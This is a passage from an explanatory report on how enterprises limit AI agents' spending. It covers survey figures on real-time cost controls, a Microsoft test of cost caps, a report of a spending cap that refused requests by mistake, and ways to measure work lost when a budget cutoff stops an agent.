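Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises. Of these, 21 per cent rely only on monitoring after the fact, such as reading logs, and cannot stop an agent while it is spending. Another 30 per cent use the caps built into their platforms, and 25 per cent have built their own gateways. The share with no real-time control differed little by company size, at 18 per cent among companies with at least 10,000 employees and 23 per cent among smaller ones.

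The 21 per cent figure is based on 107 answers, so the true share could be anywhere from about 13 to 29 per cent, even if the sample were random. It may also be too low, because a further quarter of the companies control costs by sending work to cheaper models. As Microsoft points out, that lowers the expected bill but does not limit the worst case. The four answers add up to about 100 per cent, so each company apparently named one main method. If the companies that named routing have nothing else, almost half the sample could not stop a runaway in time. Some of the 55 per cent with caps or gateways presumably also have the leaks described above.

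The question concerns most large organisations. In a July survey, the market research firm IDC (2026) found that 95 per cent of enterprises worldwide had at least one workflow that regularly used AI agents.

### Work lost at the cutoff

There appear to be no published figures on how much useful work hard cutoffs destroy. The loss could be large, as in the fleet in the worked example, where a cap of 200 calls wasted every episode that needed 250. It is unknown whether real fleets lose work at a similar rate.

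In Microsoft's 27-trial test of TokenOps, the mean cost of a run fell from 6.8 cents without limits to 1.4 cents with them, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. But Microsoft does not report whether the answers were correct, and it stresses that a cost limit does not check whether an answer is right. An agent that follows the instruction to answer with what it has may finish within the cap but give a worse answer. In Microsoft's demonstration of a runaway agent, prices were hidden from the search results, so the agent could never have finished and stopping it lost nothing.

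Caps can also stop work by mistake. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes about 15 hours of refused requests, although the account showed 9,089 yen of spending, less than half the cap. A single report doesn't show how common such faults are.

Developers could use tools they already have to measure how many tasks agents fail to complete because of a budget. When Docker's software runs a set of test tasks, it records budget stops separately from errors and normal finishes. A developer could run the same tasks several times with and without the budget and compare how many the agents complete.
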